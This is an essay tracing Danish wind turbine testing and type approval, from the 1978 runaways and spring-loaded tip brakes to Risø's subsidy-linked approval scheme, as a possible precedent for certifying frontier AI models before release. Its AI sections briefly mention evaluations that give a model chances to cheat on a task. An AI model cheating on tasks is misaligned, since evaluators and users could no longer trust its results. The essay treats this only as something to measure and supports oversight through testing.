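# Wind turbine type certification as a precedent for certifying frontier AI systems

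## Certification, type approval and the question for AI

In wind turbine type certification, an independent body checks a turbine design against published requirements and, if it meets them, issues a certificate covering every unit built to that design. In Denmark nobody may install a turbine with a rotor area above 5 square metres (about two and a half metres across) without a valid certificate, according to the Danish Energy Agency's *Information on technical certification*. Commercial companies now issue these certificates, mostly against the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) wind turbine standards, the IEC 61400 series. The Test Station for Small-Scale Wind Turbines, to which the Technical University of Denmark's wind energy department traces its beginnings, opened in 1978 at Risø, a public research laboratory. It tested and approved turbine types from 1979, years before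 commercial bodies certified them against an IEC standard.

Some writers now want a comparable check on AI. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification, and a demanding version would have an outside body certify a model before its developer releases it. There is no agreed way yet to measure whether a model is safe. The Danish history is relevant because the Test Station began work before there was an international standard to test against.

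### How a turbine works and why it can destroy itself

In the early 2000s, a wind farm at Havøygavlen, on the Arctic coast of Norway, had 16 Nordex turbines of 2.5 megawatts each. One of them is a useful example because it broke the way any turbine would without brakes.

Wind flowing across a turbine blade lowers the air pressure on one side. This produces lift, as on an aircraft wing, and the lift turns the rotor (the blades and the hub that joins them). The rotor turns slowly, at 8 to 20 revolutions per minute (rpm) on the large machines in the U.S. Department of Energy's *How a Wind Turbine Works*. Most generators need a much faster shaft, so a gearbox sits between the two. In Trepka's *Components of a Wind Generator*, the gearbox on an example 1.5-megawatt turbine raises the speed from 16.7 rpm at the rotor to 1,320 rpm at the generator. The gearbox, generator and brake sit in the nacelle,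 the housing on top of the tower.

The generator also holds the rotor back. While it feeds current into the grid it resists being turned, and the speed of the rotor depends on the balance between that resistance and the push of the wind:

I × (dω/dt) = T_wind − T_generator

Here I is the rotor's moment of inertia (how hard it is to speed up), ω is its rotational speed, and each T is a torque, or turning force. In steady running the two torques are equal, so the speed stays constant. If the grid connection fails, the generator has nowhere to send its power, so T_generator falls almost to zero and nearly all of the wind's torque goes into speeding up the rotor.

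The acceleration does end eventually, for an aerodynamic reason. For a simple untwisted blade section lying flat in the plane of rotation, the driving force is proportional to

c_l × sin α − c_d × cos α

where c_l and c_d are the lift and drag coefficients and α is the angle at which the air meets the blade. The faster the blade moves through a given wind, the smaller α becomes, until drag cancels the contribution of lift. Migliore, Quandt and Miller (1995), in *Wind Turbine Trailing Edge Aerodynamic Brakes*, describe a rotor that has lost its load as accelerating rapidly towards this point of zero torque, a process that will almost certainly damage the structure unless something intervenes. The outward pull on the blades rises with the square of the speed, so a rotor at twice its normal speed has to withstand four times the pull.

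For this reason designers commonly fit two independent braking systems, at least one of which is aerodynamic. The aerodynamic brake may rotate the blade tips, or pitch the whole blade (turn it about its long axis) until the wind no longer drives it. A brake has to make the driving force in the formula negative. An ordinary blade section has a lift coefficient around 60 times its drag coefficient, and the most effective brakes that Migliore and colleagues cite reduce that ratio to about 0.3.

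At Havøygavlen the pitch drives were the only effective means of stopping the rotor, and they relied on batteries if grid power failed. According to the trade magazine NS Energy's account of the 29 October accident, the control system had signalled that the batteries were too low. An automatic cut-out would normally have kept the turbine from running in that state, but an engineer had switched it off in the software to start the turbine. Then the grid supply failed in a wind of 15 metres per second. The blades could not pitch, the rotor reached 44 rpm against a normal limit of 19, and the nacelle tore off the tower. The pull on the blades grows with the square of rotor speed, so it had increased more than fivefold.

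A few days later a Vestas test turbine at Tjæreborg in Denmark also ran too fast, after someone had changed its controller. Its main safety system failed as well, but a secondary emergency system stopped the rotor, limiting the damage to the three blades. The contrast illustrates why brakes should be independent of each other, though two accidents in different winds prove little by themselves. Engineers had been discussing the point for years. The agenda of a 1988 expert meeting held by the International Energy Agency's wind research programme included a comparison between two independent safety systems of the same type and two of basically different types (IEA Wind, 1988).

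### Tests, standards and certificates

Suppose the buyer of a turbine like this wants to know, before paying, that the rotor will stop when the grid fails. Somebody can disconnect the generator in a known wind and record how fast the rotor spins before the brakes catch it. This is a test under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, which defines testing as determining characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The result, perhaps a peak of 24 rpm, is evidence that can support an assurance, but *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, notes that a test itself includes no assurance that the object meets a requirement.

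A rotor speed of 24 rpm can be called safe only if someone has set a maximum speed and the wind in which the turbine must stay below it. Migliore and colleagues wrote in 1995 that neither the literature nor common practice gave much guidance on what wind speed a brake should be designed for. Many turbines shut down at about 30 metres per second, but designing for that speed leaves no room for gusts. Many designers chose 60 metres per second as the speed a turbine had to survive. Migliore and colleagues argued for at least 45, which is a typical shutdown speed plus an extreme gust of 15. A brake that passes at 30 may fail at 45, so a claim that the turbine "passed its brake test" means little to a buyer who does not know which wind speed the tester used.

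A standard settles such matters in advance. It is a published document that fixes requirements or a method of measurement, usually approved by a recognised body after the interested parties reach consensus. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for the turbine might require that the rotor stay below a given speed after a loss of load, while a design standard might require blade tips that rotate. Designers working to a performance standard can choose their own solution, so Carnahan and Phelps prefer this kind where possible. They also warn that a standard for a coffee pot's cord will not make the pot electrically safe if it ignores the heating element. A brake standard that ignored the batteries would be incomplete in the same way.

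The IEC's main turbine standard, IEC 61400-1, is largely performance-based. DTU's *The IEC 61400-1 turbine safety standard* explains that a turbine must be proven safe under a set of predefined load cases, each combining a mode of operation, a wind condition and a type of load.

Who does the checking also matters, and the vocabulary separates three parties:

- The **first party** provides the object. If Nordex tests its own turbine and states that it meets the standard, the statement is a declaration. Hiring a consultant does not change this if the consultant acts for Nordex and under its control.
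- The **second party** has a user's interest in the object. The company that buys the turbine is the plain case.
- The **third party** is independent of the provider and has no user interest. When it gives written assurance that the turbine meets the requirements, that is certification.

Public authorities do not fit neatly into the scheme of first, second and third parties. ISO/IEC lists regulators that protect consumers and the public among its examples of second parties, because they represent users. A state laboratory that vets turbines on the public's behalf is independent of the makers, but on this reading it is not clearly a third party. The permission that Risø gave to turbine types is therefore better called approval, and the term certification is better reserved for what the later commercial bodies issued.

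The usual reason to trust a certifier is accreditation, which is formal recognition by a higher authority that the certifier is competent and impartial. UL's *Certification* (2023), a set of slides from a testing company, gives the example of DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, which accredits UL under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. DAkkS examines UL, not the turbines. An accreditation body may draw its authority from government, but ISO/IEC also allows that authority to come from contracts or market acceptance. The resulting certificate is an assurance and carries no legal guarantee unless a law or contract adds one.

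### Certifying a design, a site or a company

"Certified" can mean different things for different objects. At 44 rpm, the tips of the Havøygavlen blades moved at 663 kilometres per hour, which implies a rotor about 80 metres across with an area of about 5,000 square metres. A turbine of that size in Denmark today would need both a type certificate and a project certificate.

A type certificate is issued to the manufacturer, supplier or importer and documents that the turbine type meets the rules in its design, testing and production. A project certificate documents how a site affects the particular turbines there. Danish rules require a project certificate for rotors above 200 square metres, and one certificate can cover a whole wind farm. The distinction matters because a design that is safe on a Danish plain may be too weak for a gusty Norwegian headland.

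A manufacturer developing a new model also needs a prototype certificate before putting the first turbine into operation. The certificate covers only that turbine at that location, for a limited time, so the manufacturer can run it and take measurements before the type is certified. The Danish Energy Agency's *Legal requirements and international standards* explains that, for large turbines, Danish law refers to certification schemes of IECRE, the IEC's certification system for renewable energy, but accepts other methods that are at least as safe.

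Management system certification instead assesses how a company runs its work. The best-known standard is ISO 9001, on quality management. A company can hold an ISO 9001 certificate and still sell a bad turbine. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement from the International Accreditation Forum and the International Organization for Standardization, says that a certificate does not imply that the company's product is superior or that the product itself has been certified.

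Checks on a company catch problems that checks on a design miss. The design at Havøygavlen included a cut-out, but someone disabled it during service. Reviewers of the design might have asked why the software allowed this, but the more direct remedy is to improve how service firms train and supervise their staff. Denmark regulates these firms. According to the Danish Energy Agency's *Quality Wind*, the government made regular servicing compulsory after two turbines collapsed within a week in 2008. Turbines with rotors above 40 square metres must be serviced by a certified company that has a quality system similar to ISO 9001 and is audited every year.

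### What there is to certify in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model may write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer on its user's behalf. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might give a model a simulated company network and record whether it can break in, or give it chances to cheat on a task and count how often it does. An evaluation is a test in the sense defined above, so even a carefully obtained score provides no assurance until someone has decided which scores are acceptable.

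Assessment before release is an examination of a model, using evaluations and the developer's own records, before the public can use it. A developer that assesses its own model is a first party, and under the ISO/IEC definition so is an outside tester that the developer controls. Certification would require an assessor free of that control.

The turbine distinctions carry over to AI fairly well. An assessor could certify a model, as with a turbine type; one use of the model, say in a particular hospital, as with a site; or the developer's procedures. Existing instruments differ in the same way. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* compares ten of them, including ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that scores models. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would provide little information about any given model, for the same reason that an ISO 9001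 certificate provides little about any given turbine.

The parallel is weaker where the certified object changes. In *AI Certification*, an early review of the field, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) expected AI technology to keep changing after certification. They advised certifiers to emphasise criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and to revise the technical criteria as the technology changes. This makes the rules more durable, but they then assess the company more than the model.

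### The industries usually compared with AI

Writers on AI governance usually look to aviation, nuclear power, medicine and finance for precedents. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes from aviation the rule that a system is presumed unfit until its maker shows otherwise, and notes that AI practice tends to reverse this. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* looks for features that risk management shares across sectors such as nuclear energy and aviation. In early 2023, the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit interviewed experts from aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and several other fields. The main lesson in its report, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), was that regulation and market forces shape what certification can do and how it matures.

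*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops that studied banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices. In workplace safety, the US regulator relies on consensus bodies to work out the practice before it makes a rule. Its rules are not meant to be novel, and making one involves seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years.

Most of these are mature systems, in which people broadly know what a safe product looks like. One reader of *Seeking paid case studies on standards*, a call for research to inform AI standards, asked for cases of industries that set standards while still confused about what safety would require. The collection that came out of the call was made public in 2024 with about forty entries, including aircraft regulation, nuclear safeguards, drug development, bank capital rules, doping controls in boxing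 and the precautions against moon life during Apollo 11, but not wind turbines. The nearest work is a report from Aarhus University, CFA (2022), which considers what emerging technologies could learn from the Danish wind industry's test sites. It describes the state as central to carrying out changes that the industry has agreed on, and notes that newer technologies have somewhat different needs.

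### The argument from precedent

The case for wind as a precedent can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Danish public bodies developed tests and rules for wind turbines before commercial certifiers took over.
2. That order helped. Turbines became safer or more reliable, or certification became sounder, than if commercial certifiers had come first or nobody had checked at all.
3. Frontier AI is now at a stage comparable to that of Danish wind power when the public testing began.
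4. The conditions that made the order work in Denmark exist for AI, or someone can supply them. Candidates include a laboratory with the skill and access to test, makers with a reason to submit their products, and something measurable that bears on safety.

The conclusion is that certification of AI models before release could develop in the same order. A public body would test and approve models with provisional methods, those methods would become published standards, and accredited commercial certifiers would then apply them. The argument needs all four premises, and someone can accept its premises about Denmark but deny that a language model is enough like a turbine for certification to develop the same way.

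## Denmark, 1973 to 1979: small builders and a public test station

After the oil crisis of 1973, the Danish government wanted to stop depending on imported oil. According to the Danish Energy Agency's historical note on the wind industry, *Vindmølleindustrien som historisk flagskib* (2011), the state funded a research programme concerned mainly with large turbines, while self-builders and small firms put up small turbines for themselves or their friends. These builders worked from experience and rules of thumb. They also had a financial motive, because the energy crises of 1973 and 1979 made wind much more profitable relative to other energy (Bloch, Ryan and colleagues, *The Danish wind energy sector's eco-system of research and testing facilities*, 2022).

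Christian Riisager, a carpenter, sold his first two turbines in 1976, and they were the first of the new period to feed the grid, according to *Danish Turbine makes 1975* on the website Winds of Change. He copied the layout of a 200-kilowatt turbine that Johannes Juul had designed in the 1950s at Gedser, on the island of Falster, with three blades upwind of the tower and an asynchronous generator. Other builders learned from *Sol & Vind Håndbogen*, a 1976 handbook on sun and wind power. Claus Nybroe, who edited its wind chapters, built his own first turbine with an engineer friend in a former hen house, according to Winds of Change.

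An asynchronous generator on the grid can turn only slightly faster than a speed that the grid's frequency fixes. At Gedser this kept the rotor near 30 rpm in any wind. At constant speed, fixed blades limit their own power. For a blade lying flat in the plane of rotation, the air's angle α follows roughly from

tan α = V / (ω × r)

where V is the wind speed and ω × r is the speed of that part of the blade. If ω stays constant, a stronger wind means a larger α. At around 15 degrees the air no longer follows the blade's surface and the lift drops. This is stall, and a builder who relies on it needs no machinery for turning the blades.

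Stall regulation has a weakness because ω stays constant only while the generator is connected. The blade tips at Gedser moved at 38 metres per second, so a wind of 15 metres per second gives an α of about 22 degrees at the tip, well into stall. If the grid fails and the rotor doubles its speed, α falls to about 11 degrees and the blade drives the rotor hard again. A stall-regulated turbine therefore loses its power limit as it speeds up, when it most needs one. Riisager's first models had no air brakes.

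### Blades from a borrowed mould

Many self-builders could make a tower and a nacelle but struggled with the blades. Erik Grove-Nielsen heard this repeatedly at the wind gatherings of OVE, a Danish renewable energy organisation, and in 1977 he set up a firm to make blades for sale. He tells the story in Winds of Change's *Økær Vind Energi 1977*. He had one employee, an old farm building and a first bank loan of 20,000 kroner. He borrowed, and later bought, a mould copied from an 11-kilowatt turbine at Tvind, a community of schools in western Jutland whose teachers and pupils were also building a turbine of about 1 megawatt. For political reasons, Tvind let anybody copy its small blade, according to *Henning Holst's Short History of the Danish Wind Industry*, Gipe's notes of a talk by a German wind developer.

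The Tvind blades were 4.5 metres long and not very efficient. They were cantilevered, meaning that only the root held them, whereas stays (bracing rods and wires) supported the blades at Gedser. Grove-Nielsen sold four sets of the Tvind blades. He then drove around Denmark with a blade sticking out of his Volkswagen, trying to persuade blacksmiths to make turbines, but none was ready to.

A month later Preben Maegaard of NIVE, a small local association, contacted Grove-Nielsen on behalf of four people who wanted to build their own. Maegaard asked for 5-metre blades and a tip speed of about 40 metres per second, which works out at 75 rpm. Grove-Nielsen delivered the first set in May 1978 to Kristian Krogh, a blacksmith in Stoholm, and several makes of turbine soon used the same blade. The numbers below come from Winds of Change and include some turbines built after 1979.

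| Make | Who built it | Early model | Blades | Number built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riisager | A carpenter | 22 kW | Own | 10 |
| Adolfsen | An electrician and mechanic | 11 kW | Økær | 7 |
| Herborg Vindkraft | Karl Erik Jørgensen, with the student Henrik Stiesdal | 22 and 30 kW | Økær | 8 |
| Kuriant | A maker of straw-bale trailers | 11 kW | Økær | 19 |
| Vestas | A maker of farm equipment, under licence from Herborg | 22 and 30 kW | Økær | 3 |

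Manufacturers that bought the same blade also adopted its designer's decisions. Grove-Nielsen's wife disliked Tvind and suggested that their blades turn the opposite way from Tvind's, so they turned clockwise. Vestas, Nordtank and Bonus all bought Økær blades in 1980, and according to Grove-Nielsen, clockwise rotation became the norm worldwide. The shared blade in effect standardized part of turbine design before anybody had written a standard, but any weakness in it would affect every make that used it.

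In the first year, Grove-Nielsen made 5-metre blades and tested each one by loading it with sandbags. This tested whether a blade could bear a steady load, but not what would happen when the rotor ran too fast. The authorities required only a 10-millimetre steel wire through each blade, joining the three blades at the hub so that a loose blade would not fly away.

### Two runaways in September 1978

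The first 5-metre blades had no tip brakes, so stopping a rotor that had lost its generator depended on a mechanical brake. On 2 September 1978 Jørgensen's turbine at Herborg spun out of control, the hub came apart and all three blades flew off. Thirteen days later Krogh's 22-kilowatt turbine at Stoholm also spun out of control, in a wind of 25 metres per second. The mechanical brakes failed, then the yaw bearing (on which the nacelle turns to face the wind) collapsed, and the nacelle fell while the owner stood inside the tower. Gipe's notes place these events in one storm on the west coast, but he warns that his sequence may be wrong. Grove-Nielsen's account is better evidence because he made the blades and gives dates.

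Such a failure may start when a friction brake that easily holds a rotor on an ordinary day slips in a storm. The power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so a wind of 25 metres per second carries over 15 times the power of a wind of 10. Once the brake slips, it heats up and the rotor speeds up, which brings the blades out of stall and increases the turning force. The load on the hub also rises with rotor speed. At 75 rpm, each kilogram at the tip of a 5-metre blade pulls outwards with about 31 times its own weight, and at 150 rpm with about 126 times.

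Grove-Nielsen stopped production and looked for an aerodynamic brake. His first idea was a set of parachutes, like those on the large Tvind turbine. Henry Jørgensen, one of his customers, talked him out of it. He said that owners annoyed by parachutes that opened too often would cut the wires and then have no protection. Jørgensen suggested blade tips that turned to act as brakes, like those on the old Gedser turbine.

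Grove-Nielsen obtained Juul's patent drawings, which dated from 1949. Juul had moved the tips hydraulically, so a hydraulic system and its controls had to work for the brake to work. Grove-Nielsen did not want the rotor's safety to rest on a control system that a self-builder had made, and he used springs instead. A tip of mass m whose centre is at radius r needs an inward force of

F = m × ω² × r

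to stay in place. The designer chooses a spring that can supply this force up to a little above normal speed. If the rotor runs 20 per cent too fast, the pull is 44 per cent above normal. The spring gives way, and the tip moves outwards and turns across the airflow. The outer part of the blade moves fastest and contributes much of the turning force, so turning it sideways both removes drive and adds drag. The brake needs no electricity and no signal from a controller.

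Development took two months. With production halted, the firm nearly went bankrupt. A contact at OVE then approached Niels I. Meyer, a professor on the board of a private innovation foundation, and a cheque for 50,000 kroner arrived within a week.

In November 1978 Jørgensen installed the first three blades with tip brakes at Herborg and wanted to test them at once. The wind was 12 to 15 metres per second, and Grove-Nielsen would have preferred to wait for less wind. Jørgensen said he would do it alone, so Grove-Nielsen hurried over with a rented chart recorder and a witness from the Technological Institute in Århus. They disabled the mechanical brake and disconnected the generator. The rotor sped up very quickly, then the tips came out noisily and slowed it down.

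The test combined the two faults that mattered, at full scale and in front of an outside witness, but it was a single run on one turbine. The wind at Stoholm had carried between four and a half and nine times as much power, so the test left open whether the tips would have saved Krogh's turbine. The brake still spread, because every builder who bought a later set of blades got it with them. Risø has no role in Grove-Nielsen's account of the invention. This qualifies the first premise of the argument from precedent, because builders produced what was probably the period's most important safety device before the public laboratory had begun to test turbines.

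### The Test Station at Risø

Denmark opened Risø in 1958 as its national centre for nuclear power research, according to DTU's *Risø*. A 1976 law widened the laboratory's work to energy research in general, and in 1977 the state set aside 35 million kroner for a wind power programme. According to the Danish Energy Agency, the basic purpose of the state's effort was to learn how to design and build large turbines. The Test Station was a modest addition to this effort, and began in 1978 in the second phase of the Ministry of Trade's energy research programme.

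The test station occupied a ploughed field at Risø, where the first job was to cast foundations for turbines. The staff were few and young. Flemming Rasmussen, who had a degree in fluid mechanics, came in 1978. Peter Hjuler Jensen came in January 1979, soon after finishing his engineering degree. He had helped to get the large Tvind turbine running and was active in OVE. In DTU Wind Energy's anniversary book, he recalls that Risø was then one of the country's main advocates of nuclear power, so people in the wind movement viewed the station critically and its staff had to do better than everyone else. Hiring Jensen from the movement probably helped.

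The station's purpose was to work with the builders. One of its first products was a manual, *Basismateriale for beregning af propelvindmøller* (Andersen, Krabbe and colleagues, 1979), which explained to people with some technical training how to calculate the forces on a small turbine and its yearly output. Builders could also have Risø run the manual's computer programs for them. *The test plant for and a survey of small danish windmills* (1980) surveyed Danish makes, listed some requirements for turbines, and explained how they should connect to the utilities' grid.

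The manual's acknowledgements describe an early conflict of interest. Its four authors had owned a company, Vindkraft, with a fifth partner. When Risø took on consultancy for the state's wind programme, it employed three of the four, and the partners thought it best to dissolve the company. That removed a commercial stake, but the station still advised the builders whose turbines it would soon have to approve. Modern accreditation rules generally forbid product certifiers to give their clients such advice.

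### Measuring Gedser, building Nibe, mapping the wind

The best evidence on how a turbine behaved over time came from the Gedser machine, which had run automatically from 1958 to 1967 without major mechanical trouble. The state and the utilities paid to restart it and measure it. *Analysis of data from the Gedser wind turbine 1977-1979* (Lundsager, Frandsen and Christensen, 1980) lists the aims as measuring the power curve, the loads on the structure (above all on the rotor) and the fluctuations in power. Per Lundsager had also written the manual's chapter on blade strength, so the two projects shared at least some expertise.

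Up to 26 sensors on the rotor recorded bending, twisting and pulling forces and the air pressure on the blade, and a 28-channel radio link sent the readings to the ground. Other sensors recorded shaft torque, electrical output and nacelle movements. Cup anemometers on a nearby 40-metre mast measured wind speed. In each of 17 short runs, the team sampled about 50 instruments 50 times a second for about 40 minutes.

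The power curve proved harder. The power in the wind through a rotor of area A is

P = ½ × ρ × A × u³

where ρ is the density of air and u the wind speed. Because of the cube, gusts add more power than lulls take away. For an average speed U with standard deviation σ, the average of u³ is about U³ × (1 + 3σ²/U²). Lundsager and colleagues put the correction at about 3 per cent and used ten-minute averages. They recorded power for nine months, but breakdowns of the turbine and the recorder left only about 117 hours of readings, and they could use only half of those. They threw out readings in which the turbine seemed to produce more power than the wind contained, as well as those from periods when it had partly stopped. An evaluation in IEA Wind (1980), the papers of an expert meeting on measuring large turbines, ended with recommendations about what to do and what to avoid.

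Even a well-equipped team, with a turbine that had a good record, needed nine months to collect about 58 hours of usable power data, which suggests that turbines were not easy to measure at first.

The programme also built two turbines of around 600 kilowatts each at Nibe in northern Jutland. One had stays like Gedser's, and the other had cantilevered blades. Gipe and Möllerström (2022), in *An overview of the history of wind turbine development*, conclude that commercial turbines descend from the small Danish farm machines rather than the large state-funded prototypes of those years.

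The third project was an atlas of Danish winds. The plan in 1977 was a collection of maps. Erik Lundtang Petersen, a Risø meteorologist, thought maps would not work and proposed a method of calculation instead. Risø and the Meteorological Institute derived the wind high above the country from 15 years of air pressure readings, then worked out how different kinds of terrain slow it near the ground. A user judged the terrain in eight directions, picked the matching graphs and finished with a pocket calculator. The result, *Vindatlas for Danmark*, gives the share of time f(u) that the wind blows at each speed u at a given height and site. With a turbine's power curve P(u), its expected energy over a period T is

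E = T × ∫ P(u) × f(u) du

An owner could now ask whether a disappointing turbine was a bad machine or stood in a bad place.

### What engineers could calculate about loads

The manual is a good guide to the state of knowledge when the Test Station opened. It starts from theory that the physicist Albert Betz had published in 1919, by which no rotor can extract more than 16/27, or about 59 per cent, of the power in the wind. The same theory gives the push on the rotor:

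Thrust = ½ × ρ × A × V² × C_T

with C_T about 0.89 for a rotor that extracts the most power. For 5-metre blades in a wind of 10 metres per second this comes to about 4,400 newtons, roughly the weight of 450 kilograms. A builder could then calculate the stresses in a blade as in a beam, and check that its natural frequencies did not match the rotor's.

All this held for a steady wind blowing straight along the axis. In their preface, Andersen and colleagues say they did not treat extreme situations or alternating loads. They gave no method for calculating gusts, wind from the side, or flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration. They also did not cover how to obtain reliable data on materials.

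The missing items were the ones likely to break turbines. A rotor that runs at 75 rpm for half the year turns nearly 20 million times, and on every turn the blade's own weight bends it one way and then the other. Whether a glass-fibre blade survives this depends on its resistance to fatigue, which a sandbag test does not measure. Lundsager and colleagues found that at Gedser, too, most of the forces on the rotor varied mainly at the frequency of rotation.

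Stresses in the Gedser turbine were generally low, which gave some reassurance. But its stays carried important forces and made the rotor stiff, so the result was of limited use to a builder with cantilevered Økær blades. Hjuler Jensen later described the basic assumptions behind the calculations of the time as incredibly uncertain. The approval work later led to *Risø's Design Basis for Small to Medium Size Danish Windmills*, which defined a set of load cases.

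### The owners and their figures

Makers sold turbines without testing them, so the owners were the first to discover faults. Asbjørn Bjerre, a former director of the owners' association, writes in the DTU Wind Energy book that most of the early makers went into liquidation when many of their machines soon broke down. He has an interest in the association's reputation, but the runaway turbines at Herborg and Stoholm are consistent with his account.

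Turbine owners founded their association on 4 May 1978 and began to collect production figures and fault reports systematically. The magazine *Naturlig Energi* printed the monthly output of nearly every turbine in Denmark, private or public. Below the figures it printed the owners' reasons for any downtime, which readers studied with particular interest, according to *Winds of Change*. Every member of parliament received the magazine. According to the Danish Energy Agency, voluntary publication of output data dates from the 1980s and the legal duty to report it from 2004, so the practice was only beginning in 1978 and 1979.

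Buyers could compare makes because energy output was easy to measure. A meter records kilowatt-hours the same way on a Riisager as on a Kuriant, and the owner who read it had little reason to flatter the maker. A buyer could divide a turbine's yearly output by its rotor area and compare the result with the brochure. When the list included several turbines of one make, a bad year for one machine mattered less. The comparison was still rough, because a poor turbine on the coast could produce more than a good one behind a wood. The wind atlas, published in 1980, made it possible to adjust for differences between sites. Fault reports had no common unit, but they showed which parts kept failing.

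Some makers would have preferred to keep their problems quiet, but Bjerre says this soon proved impossible because the owners' association had the figures. The owners then wanted the Test Station to make its solution public, including to competitors, when it solved a technical problem for one make. The manufacturers' association disagreed for a while. After several meetings and the involvement of politicians, it was agreed that the station's work and results would be open, as the owners wanted.

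## Denmark, 1979 to 1995: approval by the public laboratory

In August 1979 the staff of the Test Station, who were already advising turbine builders, began to approve turbine types. According to DTU Wind Energy's anniversary book, the work started under a Ministry of Housing subsidy scheme and moved to the Danish Energy Agency in 1981. The station could not fine makers or order turbines taken down, and it had no international standard to apply. But makers submitted their turbines because their customers' subsidies depended on approval.

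### The subsidy

In the first years, the state paid 30 per cent of a private owner's cost of putting up a turbine, according to *Wind Power*, an account written in 1992. Owners received the money only for turbines that held a certificate from the Test Station, which called it a system approval. Peter Hauge Madsen, who worked at the station, explained this condition to a United Nations meeting in Indonesia in *Wind Energy Development* (Madsen, 1991).

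Some turbine buyers were householders, which may help explain why the wind power subsidy came under the Ministry of Housing. The calculation manual by Andersen and colleagues referred people who wanted a subsidy for a turbine at their own home to the municipality. Its January 1980 edition also referred readers to a planning authority's provisional guide on permission to build, and to a booklet of 13 electricity companies' connection terms. Householders therefore already had to satisfy a planner, a municipal office and a power company. The authorities had required little to ensure the rotor's strength beyond a steel wire through the blades, and the subsidy created a reason to examine it more thoroughly.

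The effect on the market follows from simple arithmetic. A buyer who compares turbines by what it costs to obtain a kilowatt-hour per year looks at

c = P × (1 − s) / E

where P is the price, s the share that the state pays and E the yearly output. With s at 0.3 for an approved type and zero for an unapproved one, an unapproved turbine with the same output has to sell for 30 per cent less to be as good a buy. If it sells at the same price, it has to produce 43 per cent more. Few small makers can have had that much to give away. In 1989 a standard 150-kilowatt turbine cost about 185,000 dollars installed, by Madsen's figures, or 1.3 million kroner. A subsidy at the original rate would have been worth nearly 390,000 kroner on such a machine, although the state had lowered the rate by then.

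So the station did not need to penalize makers itself. If it withheld approval, a maker could in principle go on selling, but only to customers willing to forgo a subsidy worth almost a third of the price. Requiring approval also protected public money, because an investment subsidy is paid when the turbine is installed, before it has produced anything, and many of the earliest turbines had broken down quickly.

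For owners of separately connected turbines, approval probably also affected the price they received for their electricity, long after the state had paid its share of the purchase. Madsen describes two rates that the power companies paid to private owners. Surplus power from a turbine on the owner's household installation earned 70 per cent of the companies' net selling price to households. A turbine with a separate connection earned 85 per cent if it met the conditions for the subsidy.

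The state reduced the subsidy gradually as the technology matured and ended it in 1989. It also spent about 120 million kroner on wind energy research between 1976 and 1987, a tenth of the Ministry of Energy's research programme, and then reduced that funding.

### What an approval involved

The station's engineers began with the design. A maker had to document how the turbine was built and what forces it could bear, which was not easy for workshops that did not work from drawings. The founders of Danregn Vindkraft, which became an independent firm in 1981, built their first turbine piece by piece and made the drawings afterwards. When engineers from Risø inspected the prototype, they pointed out that a bearing housing would slide and that a plate would not withstand the axial load (the push of the wind along the shaft). The founders fixed both problems, and the engineers came back for a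 second visit.

To judge whether a part was strong enough, the station's engineers needed a figure for the load on it. Researchers in Denmark already had aeroelastic models, which calculate how the wind and a bending, vibrating structure affect each other. But Peter Hjuler Jensen, who was responsible for the approval scheme in the 1980s, recalls in DTU Wind Energy's book that makers such as Vestas, Nordtank and Bonus had perhaps one or two engineers each, and that nobody at these companies could interpret the results. So in the early 1980s the station drew up a simpler alternative, which it called a load paradigm. The engineers combined measurements from the 1930s of how hard the wind pressed on a turbine, at a standstill and in operation, with what they knew about dynamics. They then added a large safety margin and arrived at a short set of figures for the greatest load and for the loads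 over a turbine's lifetime.

The standstill case shows how little calculation such a method takes. Wind of speed V pushes on a parked blade with a force of

F = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C_d

where ρ is the density of the air, S the area of the blade's face and C_d its drag coefficient. Suppose that a blade is 5 metres long and half a metre wide, that its drag coefficient is 1.3, and that the storm blows at 60 metres per second. (These are round figures for illustration, and not the station's own.) The force is about 7,300 newtons, roughly the weight of 750 kilograms. If it acts halfway along the blade, it bends the root with a moment of about 18,000 newton-metres. A blacksmith with a handbook could check the root against that as he would check any beam.

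Jensen admits that some of this work resembled "the back of a napkin". From memory, he thinks the first turbines were probably five to ten times stronger than they needed to be. That does not fit easily with the number of breakdowns in the same years, unless most of them came from something other than a single overload, which is quite possible. A blade that can carry several times its greatest steady load can still crack from fatigue, and its extra strength does not help if the bearing housing slides.

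The next item was the safety system, especially the brakes. Madsen lists a check of the safety systems and a measurement of how they operated, but no required number of brakes. The runaways of September 1978, less than a year before the first approvals, had already shown the engineering need for two independent brakes.

Each brake should also be fail-safe, meaning that a fault applies it. In a common arrangement, springs press the pads against a disc unless hydraulic pressure holds them off, so a power cut or a burst hose stops the rotor. Grove-Nielsen's spring-held blade tips worked on the same principle.

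The two brakes should be independent because a shared cause of failure makes it much more likely that both fail together. If each brake fails once in 100 emergency stops and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 stops. If one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both, such as a shared controller, they fail together about once in 1,000. A friction brake on the shaft and turning tips on the blades make a good pair because they have very little in common.

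Staff from the station also inspected the factory and spot-checked finished turbines, which could reveal faults, such as poor welds, that would not show up in the drawings. By 1991 Denmark had about 3,000 turbines on the grid, so a small staff probably could not have examined each one in detail. Approving types made the job manageable, but an approval was reliable only to the extent that the turbines customers received matched the one the engineers had seen.

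The staff then tested a running turbine, either on a stand at Risø or in the field. They measured its power curve, structural loads and power quality (how smoothly it fed the grid), and checked whether it ran reliably. They tested the blades separately. These tests could take most of a year. Vestas put up a 225-kilowatt V27 turbine on the station's stand 4 in March 1989, and the staff finished its basic tests in December.

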